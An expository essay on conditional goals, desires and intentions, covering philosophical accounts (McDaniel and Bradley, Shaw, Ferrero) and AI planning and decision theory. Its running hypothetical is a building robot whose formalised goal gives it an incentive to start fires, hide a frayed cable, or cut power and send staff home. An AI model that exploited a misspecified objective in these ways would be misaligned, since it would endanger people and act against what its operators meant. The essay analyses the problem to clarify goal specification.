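# Conditional goals and conjunctive goals: does "if P, achieve Q" give an agent reason to bring P about?

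## The question and a worked example

A conditional goal states what an agent should achieve if some condition holds, such as "if it rains, bring the washing in" or "if the patient stops breathing, start the ventilator". People give each other such goals all the time and rarely have trouble with them. Philosophers of desire and intention, decision theorists and builders of automated planners have found them harder to define, and much of the difficulty concerns what such a goal implies about its condition. Someone who agrees to bring the washing in if it rains doesn't then try to make it rain. Whether a machine that maximises a number would try to bring about the condition depends on how its designers translated the goal into that number.

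Suppose a robot looks after an office building, and the manager gives it one instruction: "If there is a fire, put it out." The robot has hoses and foam. It also has access to the boiler room and a cupboard full of solvents, so it could start a fire. Does the instruction give it a reason to?

The natural answer is no. It is surprisingly easy to write the instruction down in a form that makes the answer yes.

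### Four outcomes, one comparison

Let P be the condition, here that a fire breaks out in the building today, and let Q be the target, the thing the robot is to achieve when the condition holds. There is a small snag. Nobody can put out a fire that never started, so if Q is literally "the robot puts the fire out", Q cannot be true without P and the example has only three outcomes. To get all four, let Q be that the robot runs its extinguishing routine (sprinklers open, foam on the floor), and suppose that the routine, whenever it runs, puts out whatever is burning. The day can then end in four ways:

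- a **rescue**: there is a fire and the routine runs;
- a **blaze**: there is a fire and the routine does not run, perhaps because a pump has failed;
- a **false alarm**: there is no fire, but the routine runs anyway and soaks the carpets;
- a **quiet day**: no fire, no foam.

The four outcomes form six pairs, and the instruction ranks only one of them, placing a rescue above a blaze. It leaves open how a rescue compares with a quiet day, or a quiet day with a false alarm.

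Any sensible manager thinks a quiet day is the best of the four, but that opinion comes from general knowledge about smoke and water damage, not from the sentence. "If a guest comes, offer her tea" has the same form, and the host who says it may be hoping for guests. Since one speaker wants the condition to fail and the other may want it to hold, the "if … then" form can't by itself express either wish.

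### Three readings of one sentence

A conditional goal, strictly understood, ranks P with Q above P without Q and leaves the cases without P out of the ranking. Two other goals are easy to mistake for it. The conjunctive goal is that P and Q both be true: there is a fire and the routine runs. The material-conditional goal is that P be false or Q be true: either there is no fire, or the routine runs. (The name comes from logic, where the "material" conditional is the most undemanding sort of "if", false only when its first part is true and its second part false.) On the four outcomes they look like this:

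| Outcome | Conditional goal | Conjunctive goal | Material-conditional goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue (P, Q) | better than a blaze | met | met |
| Blaze (P, not Q) | worse than a rescue | not met | not met |
| False alarm (not P, Q) | unranked | not met | met |
| Quiet day (not P, not Q) | unranked | not met | met |

All three goals rank a fire with a rescue above a fire without one, so a manufacturer that tested the robot only in buildings already on fire would learn nothing about which goal it had installed.

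The readings differ in how they count a day without a fire. For a robot with the conjunctive goal, such a day is as much a failure as a day on which the building burns down. For a robot with the material-conditional goal, it is as much a success as a rescue. Since a rescue can go wrong and a day without a fire cannot, this robot does best if no fire ever starts. That is closer to what the manager wants, but it gives the robot a reason to prevent fires, which the manager didn't ask for. A robot that cuts the power and sends the staff home to reduce the fire risk is acting on that reason. On the conditional reading, a day without a fire is neither a success nor a failure, and philosophers of desire would call the desire cancelled.

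People use the two substitutes mostly because each is a single statement that is true or false of the world. Goals take that form in a classical AI planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a state where the goal statement is true. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, encountered the difficulty in an example about a raincoat. They define a proposition as a goal if, in every circumstance, having it true is at least as good as having it false, all else being equal. Their agent prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not to otherwise, so neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off is a goal. One of their repairs makes the goal "I am not out in the rain, or I am wearing a raincoat", which has the material-conditional form. Another compares only outcomes in which the agent is out in the rain, and among those, wearing the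 coat is itself a goal.

In Wellman and Doyle's framework, the two repairs lead to the same comparison. "All else being equal" also holds the rain fixed, so the agent compares coat with no coat in the same weather. The repairs differ once someone drops that clause and treats the either-or statement as something to make true by any means, because staying indoors would also make it true. Their agent also prefers to be out of the rain, but they list that as a separate preference, and the building manager never gave the robot a corresponding preference about fires.

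### Permission, incentive and requirement

Asking whether a goal "licenses" an agent to bring about the goal's condition, P, combines three questions. A goal *permits* bringing P about if nothing in the goal counts against doing so. It gives an *incentive* to bring P about if the agent gains, by its own objective, from making P more likely, and an incentive against P if the agent gains from making P less likely. It *requires* P as a means if the agent cannot reach the goal without bringing P about.

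The conditional goal permits the robot to start a fire only in the sense that it does not forbid it. Lighting the solvents and then dousing them leads to a rescue, while doing nothing leads to a day without a fire. The goal does not rank one above the other, so it neither gives the robot an incentive to start a fire nor requires it to. Any prohibition on arson has to come from another goal or rule. The conditional goal may well require the robot to keep its tanks full, but full tanks prepare it to achieve Q without making P more likely.

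The conjunctive goal gives the robot an incentive to start a fire whenever a fire is less than certain and the robot has a fair chance of putting out what it lights. It requires the robot to start one only in a building where no fire would otherwise occur. In a building where faulty wiring causes a fire every afternoon, the robot can wait for one. The material-conditional goal never requires the robot to start a fire. It permits the robot to start one if the robot is sure its pumps will work, because a fire then makes no difference to whether the goal is met. If the robot has any doubt about the pumps, it has an incentive not to start a fire.

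Incentive and permission can also differ within one machine. Suppose the designers notice that their robot has the conjunctive goal and add a rule that it must never ignite anything. The robot still has an incentive to leave a frayed cable unreported, because the cable could start a fire, and the rule does not cover cables.

### Utility, probability and expected utility

"The agent gains by its own objective" is loose talk until there is a measure of gain, and the usual measure is expected utility. It has two ingredients. A utility is a number attached to an outcome, and a higher number means that the agent prefers the outcome more. The word suggests usefulness or pleasure, but decision theorists today mostly use it as a record of preference and nothing else, so a robot can have utilities without feeling anything. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is. The expected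 utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that the agent performs the act:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} \Pr\nolimits_a(o) \times U(o)$$

Here *a* is the act, *o* runs over the outcomes, and the theory's advice is to choose the act with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* includes an example about whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. A walker with an umbrella ends up dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. A walker without one ends up wet (0) if it rains and dry and unburdened (10) if it doesn't. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, while leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

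If the utilities are instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and unburdened, their order is unchanged. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the agent should now leave it. An expected-utility agent's choice therefore depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order. The choice of zero and unit doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

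This machinery requires a number for every outcome the agent might reach. The manager's instruction ranks two outcomes but leaves out the quiet day, so somebody has to invent a value for it. Whether the robot gains from a fire depends on that value.

The second concerns control. In the umbrella case, the chance of rain is 0.6 in both rows of the calculation because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the word "state" only for things outside the decision-maker's control, such as rain. For a robot with a cupboard of solvents, a fire is not a state in this sense, because the robot can start one. The probability of a fire may be one in a thousand if the robot sits still and close to one if it strikes a light, and that difference affects the result of the formula.

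### Umbrellas in the early 1990s

AI researchers wanted goals with "if" clauses by the early 1990s. In a 1993 AAAI symposium paper, *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals*, Boutilier objected that planners worked towards one fixed goal state, while sensible goals change with circumstances. For example, an agent's goal is to have its umbrella with it if it is raining, and to leave the umbrella at home if it is not. The second goal is not a fallback for failing at the first, since the agent can also leave its umbrella at home when it rains. The next year, Tan and Pearl's *Qualitative Decision Theory* set out a framework for desires of the form "desire this if that", in which a more specific desire can override a general one.

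Boutilier defines "if P, then ideally Q" to mean that Q is true in all the most preferred situations in which P is true. The definition uses a complete ranking of situations, but the conditional constrains only how the situations where P is true are ranked, so many complete rankings fit it.

Boutilier's first attempt at deriving goals from such a ranking counted as a goal whatever is true in the best situations that fit the agent's beliefs. An agent that sees clouds expects rain, so it rains in every situation that fits its beliefs, and "it rains" became a goal alongside "have the umbrella". Boutilier commented that "we should not expect an agent to make it rain!" and revised the method to allow only propositions the agent can control as goals, and to hold fixed only the agent's beliefs about things it cannot influence.

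The repaired definition solves the problem for the rain but not for the fire, which the robot can control. The robot may still cause or prevent the fire, whichever its complete ranking favours, so its choice depends on how it ranks a rescue against a quiet day. Boutilier (1994) states this limit explicitly in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*. "If A, do B" is sound advice when A is fixed or beyond the agent's control, but A is often within the agent's power, and then it may be better to "change A" than to "do B".

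The same problem arises with expected utility. Pearl's *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (1993) interprets "you ought to do A if C" to mean that once you observe C, doing A has a much higher expected utility than not doing it. In Boutilier's example, this criterion gives the right advice about umbrellas on cloudy days. But it also implies that someone caught under a cloud without an umbrella ought to stop the rain, because it does not represent what the agent can control unless a causal model is added. Pearl called this advice useless. He also distinguished finding a condition true from making it true. In a drought, wet ground suggests recent rain if you come across it, but not if you have just emptied a watering can there. Similarly, a fire is evidence about the wiring if the robot discovers it, but not if the robot lit it.

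The robot could avoid all this if its goal were a procedure that runs when a certain event occurs and certain background conditions hold, as in many working agent systems. It would run its hoses when the alarm goes off but do nothing to set the alarm off, because it doesn't compare outcomes. In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues pointed out that a program with no description of the state it is trying to reach cannot check whether it has reached that state, whether the state has become impossible, or whether two of its goals interfere with each other. They proposed giving each goal such a description alongside its plans. But someone writing that description for the fire robot might write "there is a fire and the routine has run", which could again give the robot a reason to start a fire.

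## Conditional desires: satisfied, frustrated or cancelled

A planner's goal description is a statement to be made true, and many philosophers treat desire in much the same way. On the view that Shaw calls standard in *Desire and Satisfaction* (2020), a desire relates a person to one proposition, the desire's content. The desire is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated if it is false. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) credit Dennis Stampe with the idea that a desire's satisfaction is simply the truth of its content.

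The standard view has trouble with a case in which Tom wants to eat but loses his appetite before the meal. If he eats anyway so as not to offend his host, the proposition that he eats is true, so the view counts his desire as satisfied. If he skips the meal and goes to bed, the view counts the desire as frustrated. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley, whose 2008 article *Desires* set off much of the recent debate, found both verdicts plainly wrong. Tom doesn't get what he had wanted when he eats only out of politeness, and he misses nothing if he goes to bed instead.

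Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, had already described such desires as "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to swim only if she still feels like it then. Parfit thought this natural for desires whose fulfilment we expect to enjoy, because the enjoyment disappears along with the desire.

Other desires don't depend on the person continuing to have them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions and strongly wanting her to succeed, while knowing that the feeling will fade and that they will never meet again. His desire for her success isn't conditional on his continuing to care. The clearest cases are desires about what happens after one's death, since a person who expects death to be the end can't make them conditional on still having them. Parfit sorts the cases by asking whether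 the person wants the outcome even if he later stops caring about it. A man who has paid for fifty years into a fund to save Venice answers yes.

Parfit was asking whether a self-interested person should give weight to past desires. He thought that a desire conditional on its own persistence can obviously be ignored once it has gone, but that the man who has lost interest in Venice is a harder case. (Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's argument that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about.) A desire like Tom's also raises the question of whether he has reason, before supper, to influence the appetite it is conditional on. He could skip lunch to stay hungry, or fill up on cake.

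### Moving the condition into the content

The easiest repair is to keep a single proposition and put the condition inside it. Shaw lists Schiffer and Persson among the philosophers who tried this kind of repair, and McDaniel, Bradley and Shieva Kleinschmidt among those who collected counterexamples. The simplest versions fail for obvious reasons.

Suppose first that the content of Tom's desire is a material conditional, which is true if he is no longer hungry at suppertime or if he eats. Then losing his appetite would satisfy the desire. So would swallowing a pill that erases the desire, a case Shaw takes from Gordon and Lycan. But such a pill doesn't seem to satisfy anyone's desire to eat. If this were the content, Tom would have as much reason to take the pill as to cook.

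Suppose instead that Tom's desire is for a conjunction, that he is still hungry and that he eats. Losing his appetite would then frustrate the desire, so he has a reason to stay hungry all afternoon. Some people do save themselves for a big dinner, but they want the whole experience, including the hunger, and not just food if they happen to be hungry.

A more refined conditional might do better. On a well-known account due to Robert Stalnaker, "if P, then Q" is true when Q holds in the situations where P is true that are most like the actual one. A roulette example from *Conditional desires*, the linguist von Fintel's slides on sentences that combine "if" and "want", also poses a problem for this approach. Dawn has bet on 8 and on 11. If the number is odd, she wants it to be 11, and if it is even, she wants it to be 8.

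If its content is a conditional, the first of those desires can be frustrated even when Dawn wins. She wins if the ball stops on 8. But if a slightly harder spin would have carried it to 23, then in the nearest situation with an odd number, the number is not 11, so the conditional is false and her desire is frustrated. If the harder spin would have carried the ball to 11, the desire would be satisfied. Dawn doesn't care where a harder spin would have carried the ball. The simpler contents also fail, since "not odd, or 11" is true when the ball stops on 2 and she loses, and "odd and 11" is false when it stops on 8 and she wins.

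These attempts fail for a general reason. If every proposition is either true or false, then whichever one a theorist chooses as the desire's content will be true or false when the number is even. The standard view then has to count the desire as satisfied or frustrated, rather than neither.

One way out is to give the desire a content that lacks a truth value when the condition fails. Von Fintel considers a conditional of this sort, which is true if P and Q both hold, false if P holds without Q, and neither if P does not hold. It gives the right result for Dawn only with a second rule, that we judge what she wants by comparing just the situations in which the content has a truth value, which are those in which P holds. The result comes from this restriction, and the special conditional adds little, because, as von Fintel points out, several rival theories of "if" all reduce the content to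 plain Q once the comparison is restricted in this way.

People do sometimes want a conditional to be true. Von Fintel's example is wanting the light to go on if the door is opened. An electrician with that desire wants the wiring to be right, and a broken wire frustrates her desire even if the door stays shut all week. Someone who says "if I become a zombie, I want you to shoot me", an example von Fintel takes from Pasternak, may similarly want an arrangement to be in place now. She isn't predicting what she will want as a zombie. Such desires give a person reason to inspect the wiring or recruit a friend, but no reason to open the door or become a zombie.

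### An object and a condition

McDaniel and Bradley concluded, against the standard view, that a desire relates a person to two propositions. The object is what the person wants, and the condition determines whether the desire applies. The desire is satisfied if both are true, which is also how Farokhi summarises the view. It is frustrated if the condition is true and the object is false, and cancelled if the condition is false, whether or not the object is true. The object of Tom's desire is that he eats, and the condition is that he still wants to eat, so losing his appetite cancels the desire whether he then dines or goes to bed.

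Ordinary desires can be treated as conditional desires whose condition is trivially true, so nothing can cancel them. In *Desires with Presuppositions*, a blog post praising the article, Chappell (2008) adds the case of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. Santa doesn't exist, but it would be odd to tell the child that her wish had been thwarted. McDaniel and Bradley compare a cancelled desire to a conditional bet that is off because its condition failed, so nobody wins or loses.

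One problem with the account concerns the desires that motivated it. If Tom wants to eat on condition that he still has this desire, then the desire named in the condition is also conditional, and stating it in full means stating the condition again. McDaniel and Bradley saw the problem and gave a more complicated analysis to deal with it, which Shaw counts against them.

A desire that seems conditional may only be outweighed by a stronger one. McDaniel and Bradley suggested that even an ordinary desire for Bob to be happy is conditional on his happiness not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. Chappell disagreed. He would still want Bob to be happy in that case and would still be sorry about Bob's misery, but he would want to avoid a billion deaths more. The desire is outweighed but not cancelled. Bradley, replying under the post, accepted that outweighing was the better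 explanation in this case.

McDaniel and Bradley also distinguished a conditional desire from a mere preference. Anyone stuck with a craving for chocolate would rather crave it and have some than crave it and have none. They held that a conditional desire implies a preference of this form, but that the preference doesn't imply the desire. When asked what else a desire needs, Bradley said it was hard to state exactly, but that it was "something warmer", with a pull like an urge. A conditional goal only ranks two outcomes, so it is weaker than a conditional desire in their sense. Neither the preference nor the warmth implies anything about whether it would be good to have the craving.

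### Tea, sugar and revenge

Another example, from someone in Chappell's class, was wanting tea on condition that there is sugar. Chappell thought it more plausible that this person simply wants tea and sugar, so an empty sugar bowl thwarts (Chappell's word for "frustrates") the desire. His test is whether going without is in some sense bad from that person's point of view.

Chappell's *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009) draws the distinction more carefully, with the example of someone who wants to try an exotic fruit and expects it to taste good. If her desire is conjunctive, she wants both to eat the fruit and for it to be tasty, and a bland fruit thwarts that desire. If her desire is conditional on the fruit being tasty, a bland fruit cancels it. Or her expectation of good taste may merely cause her to want the fruit for its own sake. Eating it then satisfies her desire even if it is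 bland, although she may not want another.

If a tea drinker wants tea and sugar together, she has a reason to borrow sugar from a neighbour, but if she wants tea only on condition that there is sugar, she does not. Other desires are merely caused by an expectation. Suppose she wants the tea for its own sake, but would lose the desire if she learned that the sugar had run out. She has no reason to fetch sugar for its own sake, but she may have a reason not to look in the bowl, since looking could stop her from making the tea. A desire can therefore give an agent a reason to preserve it even when it contains no condition.

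Revenge is a more serious example. In *Desires Based on False Beliefs* (2010), Chappell considers a man who wants someone to suffer because he wrongly believes that person injured him. Chappell argues that ordinary vengeful desires presuppose the injury. The man presumably doesn't want this person to suffer if somebody else was to blame, so finding out the truth cancels his desire. If he still wanted the innocent person to suffer, the false belief would merely have caused his desire, and Chappell finds such a man as strange as someone whose ultimate aim is to count blades of grass.

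A third avenger would want the other man both to have injured him and to suffer. He would be disappointed to learn that his enemy was innocent. If the injury had not happened yet, he would also have a reason to provoke it, as a duellist looking for a quarrel does. The avenger with the conditional desire has no such reason, however strong his desire.

People can't always easily tell which desire they have. Mariqueo-Russell (2025), in *Dead Sea Apple Cases of Disappointment*, discusses people who seem to get exactly what they wanted and still feel let down. He argues that many of them had a conjunctive desire and got only some of its parts, which led them to think the whole desire had been fulfilled. He concludes that people don't always have transparent access to what they desire. If so, people's answers to Parfit's and Chappell's questions are good but not conclusive evidence of which desire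 they have. How they react when the condition fails is further evidence. For example, someone's desire for sugar was probably conditional if they don't mind finding the sugar bowl empty, and probably not if they are disappointed.

### Shaw's defence of the single proposition

Shaw opposes the standard view, but he thinks McDaniel and Bradley's main argument against it relies on an ambiguity. "Tom's desire" can refer to what Tom desires, a proposition, or to his state of desiring it. If it refers to the proposition, "satisfied" can only mean "true". If it refers to the state, "satisfied" can mean either that the state's content is true or that the state ended in the normal way. Hunger ends normally through eating and the bodily processes that make people feel full, but not when someone takes a pill to end it. These last two meanings differ, because a man with an insatiable appetite can be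 eating, which makes the content of his desire true, while his desire to eat continues.

When Tom eats out of politeness, his desire is satisfied in the sense that what he desired, that he eat, has come true. It is not satisfied in the sense of ending normally, because it had already ended before he started eating. McDaniel and Bradley's contradiction requires the desire to be both satisfied and not satisfied in the same sense, and Shaw finds no such sense.

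Shaw holds that on the evening when Tom goes to bed without eating, his desire is unsatisfied in both senses, and that anyone who denies this is mistaken. If "frustrated" means something narrower, such as Tom feeling frustrated, then defenders of the standard view only have to replace the word with "unsatisfied".

This reply works well against the argument about Tom but less well as a general defence of the standard view, because it relies on the desire having ended before the outcome. Dawn's desire for 11 if the number is odd needn't end before the ball stops on 8, and the child doesn't stop wanting Santa to have a nice Christmas. Shaw leaves room for such cases. He claims to have shown only that the desires McDaniel and Bradley appealed to don't require two propositions. He puts the burden on their side to describe a desire that does, and Dawn's looks like a reasonable candidate.

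Shaw also proposes that desires conditional on their own persistence differ from other desires in the reasons they provide. The difference can't just be that a person wants the thing only if she desires it, since that is trivially true of everything anyone wants. Wanting a moonlight swim gives you a reason to swim only while you want to. But Alice's desire to have David Bowie's *Heroes* played at her funeral still gives her executor some reason to play it, although she no longer wants anything.

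This brings Shaw close to McDaniel and Bradley in practice. Suppose Tom is hungry at noon but knows that he will have no appetite by eight. On the two-proposition account, his noon desire gives him no reason to book a table for eight, because it will have been cancelled by then. If the desire's content is only that he eats, a meal at eight would make that content true, which looks like some reason to book. Shaw could answer that a reason of this kind has to last until the meal. That seems right, and it means Tom doesn't book the table on either account, but it brings the condition back as a rule about reasons after Shaw had kept it out of the desire.

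### Desires that nobody has thought through

Liz Harman has suggested a more deflationary explanation, on which many apparently conditional desires are unconditional ones that people haven't thought through very carefully. For example, a boy says that he wants to be a fireman when he grows up. We naturally add "if he still wants to be one", but perhaps he never did, because he took it for granted that he would go on wanting this.

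Chappell replied that treating the desire as conditional explains why the grown man is no worse off for having become a happy accountant, and asked what the alternative explains. That is a fair point about welfare, but it doesn't settle whether the boy's desire was conditional. If he had never considered losing interest, his answer to "even if you stop wanting to?" may be a new thought that the question prompted.

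Here the disagreement does affect reasons for action. If the boy unconditionally wants to be a fireman, and losing interest would stop him from becoming one, he has a reason to keep his interest alive, perhaps by avoiding exposure to other careers. If he wants to be a fireman only on condition that he still wants it later, the desire gives him no such reason. Most people would think it rather odd for a boy to protect his interest this way, which is some evidence that most children's desires like this are conditional, or at least would be after a little thought.

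### Whether satisfied is better than cancelled

So whether a desire is conjunctive or conditional usually affects what a person should do, but whether it involves one proposition or two often doesn't. Calling a desire cancelled doesn't settle how it compares with a satisfied one, though, and a theory that compares them carelessly can restore the incentive to bring P about.

In a 2008 post, Chappell considers how a utilitarian, who wants the best total, should count desires. The obvious rule is to count fulfilled desires in favour, thwarted ones against, and cancelled ones as zero. This rule ranks a fulfilled desire above a cancelled one, so it isn't neutral about whether the condition holds, although it sounds neutral. For example, a woman might want an ice cream tonight if she still feels like one. By this rule, she would do better to work up an appetite if her freezer is full. If it might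 be empty, she could do better by spoiling her appetite, because a cancelled desire ranks above a thwarted one.

An unsigned comment under the post suggests that such a ranking may be part of the desire itself, so that wanting something on a condition implies preferring that the desire be satisfied rather than cancelled. One of von Fintel's examples counts against this. A football fan wants Borussia Dortmund to win the Champions League, but if they don't, he wants Barcelona to win. His second desire is satisfied if Barcelona win and cancelled if Dortmund do, and he would much rather have it cancelled. The commenter's proposal wrongly implies that he prefers a Barcelona victory to a Dortmund one.

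## Conditional intentions and the means to carry them out

A football fan can want Barcelona to win if Dortmund don't, and do nothing about it. But someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it, so philosophers of action hold her to certain standards. One of these is means-end coherence, the principle that a rational agent takes the steps she believes necessary to do what she intends. If a man intends to catch the nine o'clock train, knows he must leave by half past eight, and plans to stay at home until nine, he is making a mistake, however good or bad his reasons for the trip.

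This standard seems to turn any conditional intention into a demand for its own condition:

1. The agent intends to do Q if P.
2. Doing Q in circumstances where P holds cannot happen unless P holds.
3. A rational agent takes the necessary means to what it intends.
4. So a rational agent that intends to do Q if P must bring P about.

Most of the distinctions that show where this argument goes wrong come from Ferrero's *Conditional Intentions* (2009), which takes its examples from Mozart's opera *Don Giovanni*. Don Giovanni, a nobleman who seduces women and abandons them, wants to seduce Zerlina, who is engaged to Masetto. Masetto intends to beat Don Giovanni if he tries. By the argument above, Masetto ought to get him to try. That is absurd, but the mistake is not the same for every kind of condition.

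### Conditions on having an intention

Late in the opera, Don Giovanni invites a statue to dinner. Before this scene, someone might say, "If Don Giovanni invites the statue, the statue will dine with him." Ferrero points out that this sentence has two readings. On the external reading, an invitation would lead the statue to form an intention to dine, either by simply causing it or by giving the statue a reason. On the internal reading, the statue already has a conditional intention to dine with Don Giovanni if invited.

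If the condition is external, the argument's first premise is false. Someone who says "if we have children, we'll move to the suburbs" may only be predicting what she will decide. In that case, she does not yet have an intention about the suburbs that she could take the means to carry out.

An internally conditional intention is in force from the moment the agent forms it. Ferrero contrasts it with a suspended intention, which would require nothing of the agent until its condition came true. Before Masetto knows whether Don Giovanni will try anything, coherence requires him to take the steps necessary to be ready, such as having a stick to hand if he needs one. Once he believes that the attempt has happened, coherence requires him to take the means to the beating itself. Some conditional intentions look suspended because there is nothing to prepare. A woman with a lottery ticket may have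 firmly decided how to spend the jackpot but may have nothing to do about it before the draw.

### Elvira's two conditions

When Elvira first appears, she sings that if she finds the traitor and he does not return to her, she will tear his heart out. Finding him is an enabling condition, because she can't kill him otherwise. His not returning is a restrictive condition, because she could still kill him if he returned but doesn't intend to.

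The premise about means fails for restrictive conditions. It treats anything without which the agent could not carry out her intention as a means, whereas means-end coherence, as Ferrero describes it, requires only the steps necessary for doing Q if P turns out to hold. Elvira may need a knife in case Don Giovanni does not come back. His not coming back determines when she is to act, so it is not one of the steps she must take. Coherence therefore leaves her free to do as she likes about the condition, provided that she doesn't spoil her chances of acting if it holds. She may try to win him back or drive him away. Driving him away might be foolish or cruel, but it would not be incoherent.

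Elvira's attitude to finding him is different. She has to find him before she can kill him, so the words "if I find him" add nothing about her aim. As far as that condition goes, she simply intends to kill him, and the premise about means does apply to finding him. She still doesn't have to bring that about, because she might run into him without looking. Ferrero concludes that coherence doesn't require her to search. But it does require her not to make finding him impossible, and she would be repudiating her intention if she deliberately went to live in seclusion.

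By the same reasoning, if she could meet him only by searching, she would have to search or give up the plan. So the means-end argument succeeds in one sort of case, where the condition is enabling, the agent can bring it about, and it won't come about any other way. The robot with the conjunctive goal was in the same position in a building where no fire would otherwise occur.

### When the condition fails

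Suppose a nurse says, "If the patient is still alive tomorrow, I will change his dressing." If her intention were to make a material conditional true, she could carry it out by killing the patient tonight. Some philosophers treat cases like this as the main evidence against the material reading. Ferrero thinks they are weaker evidence than that. A defender of the reading can reply that killing the patient would carry out the nurse's intention, even though her professional duties forbid it.

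Ferrero's own objection is that carrying out an intention is an achievement. If the patient dies in the night of natural causes, the nurse has achieved nothing with respect to the dressing. Ferrero also calls it ludicrous to think that people could strengthen their resolve by planning for wildly unlikely events and counting each one that doesn't happen as a plan carried out.

The two views also differ about the nurse's intention after the patient dies. On the material reading, it still applies to her and now permits her to change the dressing or not. On Ferrero's view, it has become moot, much as a desire can be cancelled. It no longer applies to her, and she has to "go back to the drawing board" and decide what to do instead.

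The material reading also has an odd implication when the target becomes impossible. Don Giovanni intends to wear the clothes of his servant, Leporello, if he tries to seduce Elvira's maid. Suppose he can't find Leporello. On the material reading, he can then carry out his intention only by leaving the maid alone. Ferrero finds it more natural to say that the plan about the clothes has lapsed and that Don Giovanni is free to try in his own clothes.

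Calling a conditional intention achieved only when it is carried out, and not when it becomes moot, carries some risk. An agent that valued carrying out its intentions for their own sake would prefer that outcome, so it would have a reason to bring their conditions about. For example, a first-aider who badly wants to use her training may catch herself hoping for an accident. That preference is an extra desire and does not come from means-end coherence.

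### Masetto and the carjacker

Masetto's plan is what Michael Bratman calls a precautionary plan, one that deals with an event the planner would rather avoid. Ferrero thinks Masetto can consistently intend to beat Don Giovanni if Don Giovanni attempts the seduction, while also doing his best to prevent the attempt. His efforts might fail, and he wants to be ready if they do. If they succeed, he achieves his main aim of making the plan to beat Don Giovanni pointless, but he does not carry out that plan.

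Ferrero also imagines a Masetto who tries to make sure that the seduction happens, presumably because he wants an excuse for a fight. He has the same intention as the first Masetto, to beat Don Giovanni if Don Giovanni tries to seduce Zerlina, and he is no less coherent. Ferrero suggests that when a plan isn't obviously precautionary, listeners often assume the speaker is also promising not to interfere with the condition. He attributes that assumption to the context rather than to the conditional form of the intention.

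American courts have had to decide whether a precautionary plan counts as an intention. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court considered a carjacking statute that applied only if the defendant intended to cause death or serious bodily harm. An accomplice had testified that the plan was to take cars without hurting anyone, but that Holloway would have used his gun if a driver had given him trouble. The Court held that an intent to harm the driver if necessary to take the car was enough. Such a robber presumably hopes the driver will hand over the keys. That hope is good evidence that he doesn't want resistance, but it doesn't show that he lacks the intent to harm someone who resists.

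The law can't treat every condition in this way, though. *A Conditional Intent to Perform* (Klass 2009) discusses promissory fraud, a doctrine on which anyone who makes a contractual promise implicitly represents that they intend to keep it. Nobody intends to keep a promise whatever happens, so in a sense every promisor's intent is conditional, and they can't all be frauds. But some undisclosed conditions clearly should make a promisor liable. For example, a builder who takes a deposit intending to do the work only if no better job turns up seems liable in a way that a builder who won't work through an earthquake does not.

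### Putting out fires and ending poverty

The fire robot's condition is hard to classify. If Q is literally "put the fire out", a fire is an enabling condition. Applied mechanically, the rule about enabling conditions then implies that a firefighter who intends to put out any fire in the building can't coherently make fires impossible, for example by replacing all the flammable materials with concrete. This can't be right, since a good firefighter would gladly do that.

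Gillessen, in *Reasoning with Unconditional Intention*, gives a similar example of a rich philanthropist who intends to eliminate poverty. The content of her intention entails that there is poverty, but she can be fully rational without intending that there be poverty. Gillessen uses the case to show that intention differs from belief, since an ideally rational person believes whatever her beliefs entail. The case also refutes a quick argument for the means-end conclusion, on which an agent who intends "Q in circumstances P" must intend P because the one entails the other. The example alone does not settle whether the philanthropist must treat poverty as a necessary means.

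Ferrero uses an example in which Don Giovanni tells Zerlina, "I will marry you if you consent." Her consent is an enabling condition, so he can't coherently make it impossible. If he says instead, "I will marry you if you consent by next week", the deadline is a restriction he has added to that condition. He can then sincerely propose while trying to stop her from accepting in time, as long as he stays able to marry her if she does. Ferrero admits that this looks bizarre, but it is coherent.

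The firefighter's condition can likewise be both enabling and restrictive, since she can't put out a fire unless there is one, and she intends to act only if there is one. But Elvira intends to kill Don Giovanni and fails if she never finds him, whereas the firefighter has no comparable project of putting out a fire and fails at nothing if none starts. Classifying such a condition therefore requires asking what the agent is committed to, as well as whether Q is possible without P. An arsonist who lights fires for the glory of extinguishing them has Elvira's kind of intention, although he and the firefighter might describe their plans in the same words.

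Restrictions can also concern how a condition comes about. Don Giovanni could offer Zerlina a huge sum to marry him, but he may want her to accept purely out of love. In that case, Ferrero says, he intends to marry her if she accepts exclusively for that reason, and bribing her would not help him carry out that intention. The building manager could similarly tell the robot, "If a fire starts that you did not cause, put it out." But this instruction doesn't cover fires the robot causes by accident.

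### Davidson on real and apparent conditions

In his 1978 essay *Intending*, Donald Davidson denied that clauses like "if I find him" express real conditions. According to Ferrero, Davidson held that a real condition is a reason for acting that the agent has at the time of the intention. Being able to do something is not a reason for or against doing it, so a speaker who adds a clause about ability is only warning the audience that the plan may fail. On this view, Elvira unconditionally intends to kill Don Giovanni, and she mentions finding him only to warn people that she may not succeed.

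Ferrero agrees that the two sorts of clause differ but thinks Davidson was wrong to dismiss one of them. Agents need to keep track of enabling conditions to notice when their plans conflict. For example, Don Ottavio plans to stay home and read Molière's play about Don Juan. He is then invited to a party at Don Giovanni's, where he could confront the man who killed his fiancée's father, whose death he has sworn to avenge. Because he knows that reading requires him to stay home and revenge requires him to go out, he can see that he must give up one of the plans. Ferrero accepts Bratman's objection that Davidson's account would let an agent unconditionally intend two courses of action that she already knows are incompatible.

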